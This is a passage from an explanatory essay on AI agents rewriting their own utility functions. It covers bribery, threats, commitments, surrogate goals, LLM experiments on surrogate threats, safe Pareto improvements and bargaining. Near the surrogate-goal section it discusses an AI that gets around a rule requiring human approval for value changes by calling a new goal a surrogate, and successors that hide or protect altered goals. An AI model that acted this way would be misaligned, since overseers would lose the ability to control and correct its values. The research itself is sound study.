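Foresight saves him here, though the exact result depends on arbitrary details. If the pills ran out at 4% instead of zero, the stopping points would be 10%, 16% and so on up to 100%, and he would refuse even the first pill. If he didn't know how many pills there were, he couldn't reason back from the last one.

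Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to put up a "Schelling fence" at 95% before he starts. The fence is named after the Schelling point, here meaning an arbitrary point that people treat as a special dividing line. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give a friend his most valuable possessions to destroy if he takes a sixth. This gets him the full $5 million. The later Gandhi will still wish the fence were at 90%, and he will respect it only while he values the possessions more than the next payment and whatever might follow it.

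The arrangement with the friend works much like the 10,000-point penalty, but it penalizes Gandhi only if he takes more than five pills. A penalty on every change discourages instalments in a different way, because the briber has to cover it each time. If each successor kept the penalty, a hundred small changes to the car factory's agent would require bribes totalling at least 500,000 cars. A sensible briber would cover the penalty once to have it removed, then offer small bribes for the remaining changes. If the agent foresaw this, it would demand a first bribe large enough to cover the later losses too.

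*Schelling shifts during AI self modification* (2018), a LessWrong essay that builds on the Gandhi story, calls this failure of foresight a Schelling shift. It occurs when an agent does not properly anticipate that altering a parameter will make its next version more willing to alter that parameter again. An agent with the perfect foresight in Theorem 16 could not make this mistake, but real agents may be much worse at predicting themselves.

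### The agent that came to hate paperclips

An agent that understands itself correctly can still go wrong if it gets an offer it had no reason to expect. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To make sure they can trust each other, both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Both expect the universe to contain more of each as a result, and so far the change has served U0 well.

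The two allies then unexpectedly meet a powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips. It credibly threatens war unless they adopt its utility function. They agree, because the three together could make so many thumbtacks that, by the allies' shared utility function, the gain outweighs the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser has agreed to two changes, each of which it judged an improvement, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

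The story has no numbers, so we can add some. Let U0 be the number of paperclips, and let U1 be half the number of paperclips plus half the number of thumbtacks.

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | U0 | U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alliance, no third agent | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Alliance, then war | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Alliance, then surrender | 0 | 300 | 0 | 150 |

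When the third agent arrives, the allies compare 40 with 150 and surrender, whereas an agent that still held U0 would compare 40 with 0 and fight. Adopting U1 may still have been the right decision at the time. If the agent thought there was a 10% chance of meeting the third agent and being worn down to zero paperclips, joining the alliance gave 0.9 × 150 = 135 expected paperclips, compared with 100 for staying out.

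### A veto for past utility functions

Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximiser should have protected itself when it made its first change. Besides giving weight to thumbtacks, U1 could include an enormous penalty for any later change that makes things worse as measured by U0. If the agent adds such a penalty at every change, it will eventually change its utility function only when the change is an improvement by every utility function it has ever held.

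The veto is more selective than Holtman's penalty because it leaves beneficial changes alone. With the veto, Gandhi would stop after five pills because the original Gandhi would object to the sixth, and he wouldn't have to set a limit in advance. The veto can also handle offers that nobody foresaw, which matters most in the paperclip case. An agent with the veto fights the third agent and saves 40 paperclips, which raises the value of the alliance from 135 paperclips to 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 40 = 139.

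But the agent joined the alliance to gain its partner's trust, and the partner will want to know about the veto. In the example, the veto leaves the thumbtack maximiser with 40 thumbtacks from war instead of 300 from surrender. With the same 10% chance of meeting the third agent, the alliance is worth 165 thumbtacks on average if the paperclip maximiser has no veto and 139 if it has one. The thumbtack maximiser would get only 100 alone, so it might still join, but it would prefer an ally without the veto. If the alliance fails, the paperclip maximiser gets 100 paperclips instead of an average of 139. If the partner would certainly have joined without the veto, and the veto makes it more than about 10 percentage points less likely to join, the veto does more harm than good by U0.

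Miller and colleagues worry about a different loss of trust. Judged by U0, the best successor would change its function again whenever this would lead to more paperclips, even at the expense of thumbtacks. A veto for U1 could block such changes. So when the agent adopts U1, it has a reason to add a clause that restricts its successor's freedom to protect U1 in the same way. A thumbtack maximiser that noticed the clause would have little reason to rely on its ally's new preference for thumbtacks, since the next change might easily erase it.

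A plain veto for every past function doesn't have this problem. It only adds conditions that a later change must meet, so it makes the weight on thumbtacks harder to remove. The agent has to choose between a veto that also binds it to U1, which its partner would accept, and a one-sided arrangement that favours U0, which may lose it the alliance. The plain veto becomes more restrictive with each new function, so an agent with a long history might have to reject nearly every change, including ones that would help it by its present function.

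The veto also doesn't ensure that the agent ends up better off by U0 than it started, because the agent compares accepting a change with refusing it in its current circumstances. If the third agent were strong enough to destroy every paperclip in a war, and offered to spare one in return for surrender, the change would pass the veto, even though the agent would have gone from an expected 100 paperclips to one.

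Miller and colleagues also expect that a provision of this sort would probably keep the weight on paperclips from falling to zero, even after many changes. It would fail if someone bribed the agent with enough paperclips, because U0 would then give the agent no reason to use the veto, even if its successor did not care about paperclips at all.

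## Threats and promises

A threat can force an agent to give up its utility function. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a villain with a neuroscanner offers only to refrain from harm, whereas a briber has to offer the agent something it wants. An agent that expects threats may also change its function in advance, either to make itself a poor target or to make its own threats and promises believable.

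### A threat that demands a change

Suppose 10 paperclips exist and the paperclip maker would make 90 more if left alone. A briber offers it 150 extra paperclips to install U1, which gives no weight to paperclips. A villain instead threatens to kill the paperclip maker and destroy the existing paperclips unless it installs U1.

| | Nobody interferes | Bribe | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep U0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
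| Install U1 | 10 | 160 | 10 |

The agent installs U1 in both cases. The successor won't make any paperclips, so the conduct loss is 90 each time, which is less than the response gain of 150 for the bribe or 100 for the threat. But the bribe leaves 60 more paperclips than if nobody had approached the agent, and the threat leaves 90 fewer. The test for a change treats the two cases alike because it compares only the options the agent has now. Miller and colleagues note that a credible threat to destroy enough paperclips could compel a change that leaves the agent worse off, by its current function, than if it had never been threatened.

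A briber has to give something up when the agent accepts, while a villain has to do so only when the agent refuses. If the villain's threats always work, he can make any number of them while losing almost nothing. He can also keep his word more easily once the agent has changed, because he only has to put away his gun, while the briber has to hand over paperclips he would rather keep. But the villain has to persuade the agent that he would shoot, which is difficult because shooting an agent that has refused will not get him the change he wanted. As Miller and colleagues put it, the victim should believe that the blackmailer will do harm if and only if the victim refuses.

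Giving in can also invite more threats. Suppose everyone knows how the agent responds to villains. If it gives in, it has a 50% chance of meeting one. If it refuses, the chance is only 5%, since few villains bother. An agent that gives in can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 paperclips, and one that refuses can expect 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 100 = 95. So the agent does better by U0 if it is known to refuse, even though refusing leaves it with 10 fewer paperclips once a villain has turned up. Bribes create no such conflict, because a reputation for accepting good offers attracts more of them, and each is an improvement by the function the agent holds at the time.

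A reputation for refusing to give in to threats helps only against villains who have heard of it. To keep that reputation, the agent must also refuse when a threat arrives and giving in looks better, which is why it might want to build the refusal into its utility function.

### Making one's word believable

Nobody will believe an agent's threat or promise if carrying it out would be costly and the agent would by then have nothing left to gain. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic study of how people can make threats and promises believable by binding themselves in advance. An agent that can rewrite its utility function can bind itself in an unusually direct way.

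Miller and colleagues describe a game in which Alice chooses to be nice or mean, and the agent then decides whether to reward her. They give no numbers, so suppose the agent's utility under U0 is 10 if Alice is nice and unrewarded, 7 if she is nice and rewarded, and 2 if she is mean. Alice most prefers being nice and rewarded, and least prefers being nice and unrewarded.

The agent promises Alice the reward if she is nice. But once she has been nice, the agent gets 10 if it keeps the reward and 7 if it hands it over, so it will keep it. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the agent gets 2. Both would have preferred that Alice be nice and the agent give her the reward.

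Now let the agent install a U1 that is the same as U0 except for a penalty of 4 for breaking this promise.

| | U0 | U1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is nice, the agent breaks its promise | 10 | 6 |
| Alice is nice, the agent keeps its promise | 7 | 7 |
| Alice is mean | 2 | 2 |

After Alice has been nice, the successor would get 7 by paying and 6 by breaking the promise, so it pays. If Alice can see the penalty, she expects this and is nice, and the agent gets 7 by U0 instead of 2. The response gain is 8, since a perfect bluff would have brought 10 instead of 2, and the conduct loss is the 3 that the reward costs. Any penalty above 3 works equally well because the agent never incurs it. With a penalty below 3, the successor would still break the promise, and with exactly 3 it would be indifferent, so Alice couldn't rely on it. If she can't see the penalty, she will be mean as before.

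The same method works for a threat that the agent would lose utility by carrying out. Here the agent offers no reward but threatens to punish Alice if she is mean. Punishing her would reduce the agent's utility from 2 to 1, so with U0 it would not do it, and Alice knows this. If the agent gives itself a visible penalty of more than 1 for failing to carry out the threat, Alice expects to be punished if she is mean. If she would rather be nice without a reward than be punished, she is nice, and the agent gets 10.

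A threat that works is better for the agent than a promise that works, because the agent never has to carry it out. But if Alice is mean anyway, the agent has to punish her and gets 1, whereas with a promise it would owe her nothing and still get 2. If she complies with probability r, the threat has an expected utility of 10r + (1 − r), which is more than 2 when r is above 1/9.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent give itself significant disutility from breaking its word in situations like these. If the penalty covered threats as well as promises, Alice would have reason to worry, because the agent would rather threaten her and get 10 than promise her a reward and get 7. She would be better off with an agent that could bind itself only to promises.

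With Omohundro's revenge term, the agent values retaliation itself, even when it has to give something up to retaliate. The term deters an opponent only if the agent reveals it and the opponent believes the agent has it. In the game with Alice, a bonus of more than 1 for punishing her is enough to make the successor retaliate, but a bonus above 9 would give the successor more than 10 by U1 when Alice is mean. The successor would then prefer her to be mean and might provoke her. A penalty for failing to retaliate, however large, does not have this side effect.

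The economist Robert Frank treated human emotions as commitments of this kind. In the title of a 1987 article, he asked whether *homo economicus*, if he could choose his own utility function, would want one with a conscience. He developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Guilt resembles the penalty for breaking a promise, and someone who would feel terrible about cheating a partner is a safer partner. Anger resembles the taste for revenge, and it makes people worse targets for a thief if they would pursue him even at a great loss to themselves. People do not choose these feelings as the agent chooses U1, but they can benefit in the same way if others can tell that they have them.

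An agent that expects to deal with others again may have less need for such changes, because it has a reputation to protect. Miller and colleagues give two reasons why reputation might not be enough. The immediate gain from cheating may be too large, and an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose from a bad reputation. If it cheats Alice, it can regain the trust of later partners by adding a penalty for cheating to its utility function. Others will foresee this and rely less on its concern for its reputation. They may even distrust it for not having added the penalty already. Miller and colleagues compare this to a magic spell that would visibly compel you to tell the truth on a first date or in a business negotiation, where anyone who knew you could cast it would wonder why you hadn't.

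### Making threats useless

The best-known case of protection against a threat is "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As the blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) recounts it, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man hands over the gold in his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him entirely irrational. He reels about the room and tells the robber, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, he says that he is in agony and asks for more. No threat or torture can now get him to open the safe.

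The man still loves his children after taking the drug, but what he wants no longer determines what he does, so harming what he loves does not influence him. He has good reason to take the drug, though whether his behaviour afterwards is rational is a separate question. The effect on his conduct could be terrible if it lasted, because nobody would want to leave children with a man in this state, so the drug is best if it wears off once the robber has gone.

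A change to the utility function can be more selective. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story in which the agent gives itself enormous disutility from ever giving in to blackmail, in a way that convinces potential blackmailers. Its other goals stay the same. Blackmailers who believe that the agent will never give in will probably leave it alone, and it will lose little by U0. If somebody threatens it anyway, it will refuse even when giving in would be better by U0.

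The penalty for giving in has to exceed the harm that a blackmailer can threaten, so no fixed penalty is large enough if threats have no upper limit. In what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, the mugger threatens something so enormous that the victim gives in even though the threat is almost certainly empty. Miller and colleagues imagine someone who claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to destroy paperclips there. If a paperclip maker gives this a probability of one in a trillion, and the threat covers a quadrillion paperclips, the expected loss is 1,000 paperclips, so it would hand over 999 to avoid it. Miller and colleagues also consider changes that would make the agent enjoy taking revenge on muggers, or stop caring about the very improbable disasters that muggers threaten.

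#### What counts as extortion?

An agent that refuses to give in to extortion needs to recognise it. Miller and colleagues imagine two players who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one refuses to accept less than $80. This seems close to blackmail, but it is hard to say how it differs from insisting on $50, or from a barista refusing to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An agent that defines extortion too broadly can't buy coffee or pay some enemies to become allies, but if its definition is too narrow, an extortioner can present his demand as an ordinary sale.

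*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible criterion: a threat is a harmful action that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. By this criterion, the barista clearly isn't making a threat, since she has her own reason not to give coffee away. But the criterion works poorly when people can choose what they want. A player who has modified himself to detest any share below $80 really would prefer to walk away from $50, so he isn't making a threat either, even if he made the change only to get the extra $30.

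Refusal can also provoke retaliation. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls a change "threatener-hostile" if it makes threats against the agent less attractive. Threateners lose from such a change, so they may punish agents that make it, to discourage others from doing the same. They would target what the agent cared about before the change, because harm to that could deter an agent from changing. Baumann does not consider this objection decisive and thinks threatener-hostile changes may still prove valuable.

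### When both sides commit

An agent that has bound itself to carry out threats may meet one that has bound itself to ignore them. If Alice had installed an aversion to giving in, she would be mean whatever the agent threatened, and the agent would have to punish her. They would end up with the one outcome that neither wanted. *Bombs and Coconuts* (Parfit 2001) describes a version in which someone disposed to fulfil threats threatens someone disposed to ignore them, and both die.

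The agent would not have bound itself to punish Alice if it had known about her aversion, and she would have had no reason to install the aversion if she had known that the agent was already bound. Each therefore does best by committing first and letting the other find out, which can start a race to commit.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in a research agenda. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each AI needs time to verify the other's commitment, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

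Suppose the resource is worth 100. Without commitments, the AIs split it evenly. If only one locks in its demand, it gets 60 and the other settles for 40. If both do, they fight and get nothing. Let x be the probability that an AI's rival has already locked in its demand without the AI knowing. Locking in yields 60(1 − x) on average and waiting yields 40x + 50(1 − x), so locking in is better if x is below 20%. If the AI also expects its rival to commit first whenever the AI waits, waiting yields only 40. Locking in is then better for any x below a third, so the AI will accept a larger risk of a fight.

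Better verification might shorten the delay, but it does not remove the motive to make aggressive commitments. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, agents that can read each other's decision algorithms may find such commitments more attractive, because they are more credible. These agents can also verify cooperative commitments, including some that make a failed negotiation less harmful.

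### Surrogate goals

An agent that can't prevent threats may still be able to influence what people threaten. A surrogate goal is one that the agent adds to its utility function so that threats will target this goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

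Baumann's example is an agent that wants money but cares more about staying alive, so others can extort money from it with death threats. It changes its utility function from U to U + V, where V gives great weight to preventing any platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. An extortioner can now threaten to make such a sphere. The agent may still pay, because it would find the sphere horrendous. But if it refuses and the extortioner carries out the threat, the only result is a new platinum sphere, and the agent survives.

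Suppose the extortioner demands something worth 10 to the agent, and the agent's death would be a loss of 100, both measured by U0. The agent gives in 80% of the time, and the other 20% it misjudges how serious the extortioner is.

| | Expected loss by U0 per threat |
|---|---|
| Keep U0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 |
| Add the surrogate goal | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Keep U0 and bluff perfectly | 0 |

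The response gain is 28, because an agent that only pretended to hate the sphere would ignore the threat and lose nothing. The conduct loss is 8, because the successor makes real concessions to prevent something that is harmless according to U0. The extortioner gets the same concessions as before. If making the sphere is as bad for him as carrying out a death threat, he has no reason to object to the change or punish it.

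#### Getting the details right

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the threatener also has no reason to switch to the surrogate if the agent cares exactly as much about it as about the original goal, so he might still threaten the original. The agent could give him a reason to switch by becoming slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. This may backfire if a threatener ignores the surrogate out of incompetence, since the agent would then refuse more often when its life is at stake.

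Even a strong preference for the surrogate might not be enough, because an extortioner who wants to make the largest possible threat can threaten death and the sphere together. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, such as one for which larger spheres are worse, so that someone who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a larger sphere instead. The surrogate should also be unrelated to the original goal. If the agent chose "prevent murder", a single death threat would target both.

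The surrogate may attract more threats. Death threats are illegal and making platinum spheres is not, so people who would never have threatened the agent's life might threaten it with a sphere. With the numbers above, the surrogate is still worthwhile by U0 unless threats become more than 3.5 times as frequent, since the agent loses 8 instead of 28 from each one. But the agent would hand over more resources, which could make extortioners more powerful. Baumann would like the change to leave threats exactly as attractive as before, but this is difficult because the cost of a sphere depends on the platinum market and on who is making it. In a follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side may know precisely how attractive the two threats are. An extortioner who finds it easier to kill the agent than the agent assumed will target the original goal.

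An agent whose relatives care about its survival has a further problem. If each of them adopts a different surrogate, an extortioner may prefer a death threat because it puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one surrogate affects only one person. If all adopt the same surrogate, people who previously had few concerns in common may become vulnerable to the same threat.

Once the successor hates the sphere, it has reason to keep this secret, so it is easier to announce the change beforehand. The successor might also want to protect the sphere goal by adding another surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Yudkowsky concluded that the idea fails for this reason. Baumann thinks the agent could solve the problem by also coming to value its new utility function for its own sake. But this would resemble Holtman's penalty for change, which let attackers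 demand payment for not altering the function.

Baumann considers whether the agent needs to rewrite its utility function at all. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses one policy for every situation, instead of choosing the best act at each moment. If the best policy according to U is to take threats to create platinum spheres seriously, the agent will do so without changing U. Extortioners would still need to know that it had this policy.

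#### Threats that do some good

A more ambitious version uses a surrogate goal that the agent would originally have been glad to see violated. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maker that expects to meet hostile agents. Its original function, U0, values green paperclips as much as any others. It visibly changes this function so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm, hoping that its enemies will make them out of spite.

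The change has a conduct loss, because the successor will try to prevent green paperclips and may destroy any it finds. The change does better by U0 only if the enemies make more paperclips than the successor prevents or destroys. Baumann considers a similar idea, in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something close to an ideal outcome, so that a threatener who carried out his threat would do a great deal of good. He calls this variant particularly brittle. One possible fix is to activate the new goal only when somebody makes a threat, so that the agent can pursue its original goals at other times. The agent would then have to recognise threats, which is also the difficulty with an aversion to blackmail.

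#### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat as seriously as an ordinary one. The surrogate goal was to prevent other people from burning their own money. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary and a surrogate version of a threat that cost the threatener the same amount. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him if he refuses, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the money.

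The aim was for the model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary threat before the change. The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the desired responses. In a third method, the model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation as it normally would. A fourth method used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

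Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. They estimate that the three-step method changed the models' behaviour there by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

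Each of the three steps ran in a separate context, so the model that made the final decision saw only an ordinary threat. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model that knew it was facing a surrogate threat would be less inclined to give in, because it would realise that the threat could not really harm the user. This is another form of the temptation to bluff, since a model that still cares only about the user has no reason to take a threat to burn money seriously unless it also wants future threats to stay aimed at the surrogate.

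These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and some of the difficulties may have disappeared since. GPT-3.5, for example, refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Many models also gave in to pointless threats until the researchers instructed them not to. More importantly, the threats were fixed in advance. The experiments measured whether a model treats the surrogate like the original goal, but they provide no evidence about the response gain because no threatener chose which of the two to target. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract.

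### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of a more general idea. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change to a game a *safe* Pareto improvement if everyone is certain to do at least as well as they would have done in the original game, however that game would have gone. (They also count changes that make no difference, unless the improvement is strict.)

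The safety condition matters because people often disagree about what would otherwise happen. If two players each expect the other to back down, neither will accept an even split, though it might be much better for both than a fight.

Their example concerns two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to send the military. Sending the military is always better for a country than not sending it, whatever the other does, so the representatives will consider only these options:

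| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both representatives make demands, their countries fight a devastating war, worth −3 to each. The countries do not know what their representatives will do, and they trust them too much to dictate a choice. But they can agree to instruct both representatives not to use the military and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The representatives then face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should play it the same way. If both make unarmed demands, however, each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same to the countries as before.

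The new instructions are an improvement whatever the probability of war. For example, in the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each representative makes a demand with probability 1/4, so war has a probability of 1/16 and each country gets 0.75 on average. The new instructions add 4 to each country's payoff whenever there would have been a war, which raises the average to 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must also be conditional, because if one country disarmed its representative unconditionally, the other could send its army. In unilateral versions, only one player gives its representative a new utility function and a restricted set of options.

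Here the principals benefit because their representatives act on a utility function that misrepresents what the principals want. A country whose representative secretly knew that the clash was harmless would make more demands, and its rival would then have no reason to take part. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that proving which utility function a representative acts on seems to require detailed knowledge of how it makes decisions. Such knowledge may be impossible to get when the representative is human.

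#### Improvements without a new utility function

One proposal is for players to make commitments that others can check by watching what the players do. In a *token game*, the players write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time. They have agreed in advance what each combination of choices will commit them to do in the real game, and the choices have no other meaning.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add the option for players to pay each other or destroy some of their own payoff. Their example is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves. If both dare, each player loses 9. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so we can expect that player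 never to concede by default.

| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This preserves how the choices compare, so the players should choose as they would have before. If the first player dares and the second swerves in the token game, the second must concede in the real one, and the first gives the second 3 of the resulting 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both dare, they draw lots between a real clash and both swerving, with a 5/12 chance of the clash, so each gets −2 on average.

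In experiments on randomly generated games, these additions made safe improvements more frequent and larger than earlier methods had, and payments helped most. Such agreements are an alternative to adopting a new utility function. If somebody can enforce them, they may bring the agent much of the response gain while it keeps U0.

Other work is not restricted to new payoffs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let agents "renegotiate". If the agents' programs would have chosen an inefficient outcome, they replace it with one that is better for both agents. For instance, the agents could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the reasoning to comparisons between games in general, including cases where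 an outsider chooses which game others play.

#### Why an agent might refuse

Agents may object to a change even if it is certain to leave everyone at least as well off as their original strategies would have, because the prospect of the improvement can alter those strategies. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If a failed negotiation leads only to a simulated war, an AI that would have demanded 50% of a resource may demand 60%. Its rival may foresee this and decline to take part.

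The rival could agree on condition that the AI demands no more than it would have if the rival had declined. This gives the rival some protection but may not be enough. An AI might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to accept a simulated war, so its demand would be the same whether or not this rival took part. The Center regards it as an open question whether agents would need the stronger assurance that the AI would have made the same demand even if it had known from the start that the rival would decline. The parties may also prefer different safe improvements, and then they have to bargain over which one to use.

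These problems make the timing of a surrogate goal important. If an AI adopts the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, it will care about the threats its demands may provoke, so it has no reason to inflate those demands. If it sets its demands first, knowing that a successor with a surrogate goal will face the threats, it can be more reckless.

A rule that protects an AI's values might prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, nobody could give that approval. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI that wanted to change its values for some other reason could claim that the new goal was a surrogate.

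## Bargaining and competition

An agent may also gain by changing its utility function when nobody is bribing or threatening it, because the change wins it a larger share of something others want. In the $100 split that Miller and colleagues describe, an agent that would suffer enormous disutility from getting less than $80 can expect to get $80, because its partner would rather have $20 than nothing.

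The new utility function has to penalise *agreeing* to less than $80, so that the agent will walk away from $50. If it instead penalised ending up with less than $80, the agent would suffer just as much when the talks failed. It would still prefer $50 to no deal, and a partner who understood this would have no reason to offer more.

Suppose that U0 for each agent is the number of dollars it receives, and that two agents who keep U0 split the money evenly.

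| | Partner keeps its function | Partner demands $80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep U0** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Demand $80** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

An agent that makes the demand gets $30 more than it would by not making it if its partner has not made the demand, and $20 less if its partner has. Miller and colleagues point out that a population may settle into a mixture of aggressive and passive utility functions. If agents meet in random pairs with the payoffs above, the mixture is stable when 60% are aggressive. An aggressive agent then gets 0.4 × 80 = $32 on average, and a passive one gets 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = $32. If no agent could change its utility function, each would get $50.

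### The Nash bargaining solution

Most negotiators have no fixed minimum like the $80, so we need a theory of what they will agree on. The standard one comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys it and its rivals. Each side's gain from an agreement is its utility under that agreement minus the utility it would have if the talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

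Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- No other agreement is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Multiplying one side's utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't affect the agreement.
- If some options disappear but the original agreement is still available, the two sides still choose it.

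Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that if two bargainers take turns making offers, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. Self-interested bargaining can therefore lead to the Nash solution, even though these conditions may better describe how a fair arbitrator would decide.

Suppose the agent's U0 is the square root of the dollars it receives, while its partner's utility is the number of dollars. The agent is risk-averse, so it values an even chance of $100 or nothing at 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as a certain $25. If x is the agent's share, the solution depends on the agent's utility function as follows.

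| Agent's function | Product to maximise | Agent's share | Value of the share by U0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | √x × (100 − x) | $33.33 | 5.77 |
| Linear | x × (100 − x) | $50 | 7.07 |

By making its function linear, the agent gains $16.67, and it is better off by the old function too.

Risk aversion is a handicap because a risk-averse agent accepts less risk of failure in trying to gain another dollar. At an even split, the partner would accept a risk of up to 1 in 51, or about 2%, for one more dollar. The square-root agent would accept only about 1%, so it gives way first. When its share falls to $33.33, both would accept a risk of about 1.5%.

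Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, in general, a bargainer's payoff under the Nash solution rises when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. They proved the same for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum possible utility gain. Under that rule the square-root agent would get $38.20, so it would still gain from becoming linear.

The result has exceptions. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave one side worse off than no agreement, such as a risky joint venture. A more risk-averse partner then needs better terms before it will sign, so risk aversion can be an advantage. In a bargaining model by the economist Osborne, where neither side is sure what the other is like, a bargainer may want to appear more risk-averse than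 he is. An agent would therefore need to know what kind of bargaining it faced before it could tell whether becoming more or less risk-averse would improve its position.

### Lying about one's utility function

Economists who studied this advantage mostly looked at people who misstate their preferences. In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) analysed a game in which each side states a utility function and the two receive the Nash solution for the stated functions. Neither side may claim to enjoy risk, and each does best to state the least risk-averse function allowed, whatever the other states. If they are dividing a single good, both state linear functions and split it equally. The square-root agent could therefore get its $50 by stating a linear function, while its partner, whose function is already linear, cannot gain by lying.

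When people bargain over several goods, they can also lie about which goods they prefer. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that the equilibria of the resulting game include divisions that the two sides could have reached by trading honestly in a competitive market, starting with equal incomes. So lying by both sides doesn't have to produce a bad division, although *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) notes that the game can have other equilibria.

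Gómez also considers bargaining in which people may claim to enjoy risk. For some pairs of stated functions, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Suppose both agents really have square-root utility, so honest bargaining would give each $50. If one agent can commit first to the function 10 − √(100 − x), the Nash solution gives it $75. The other agent can do no better than accept the remaining $25, which gives it a utility of 5, the same as the coin toss. Any division that gives each agent between $25 and $75 can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends largely on who commits first.

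This is close to the $80 demand. Under the Nash solution, each side gets at least half of its highest possible stated utility. The function above reaches half of its maximum only at $75, so stating it amounts to demanding $75. An agent could demand $80 in the same way, but its partner would prefer the coin toss.

An agent that lies about its utility function keeps U0 and gets the response gain of a perfect bluff. An agent that really changes gets the same share but leaves it to a successor with U1. If the successor makes no further decisions, the results about lying carry over directly. Otherwise, its decisions may cause a conduct loss. Suppose the linear successor wins its $50, and someone then offers to exchange the money for an even chance of $101 or nothing. The successor accepts because it expects $50.50. By U0, the gamble is worth only 0.5 × √101 = 5.02, less than the 5.77 the agent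 would have had if it had never changed. The conduct loss of 2.05 exceeds the response gain of 1.30.

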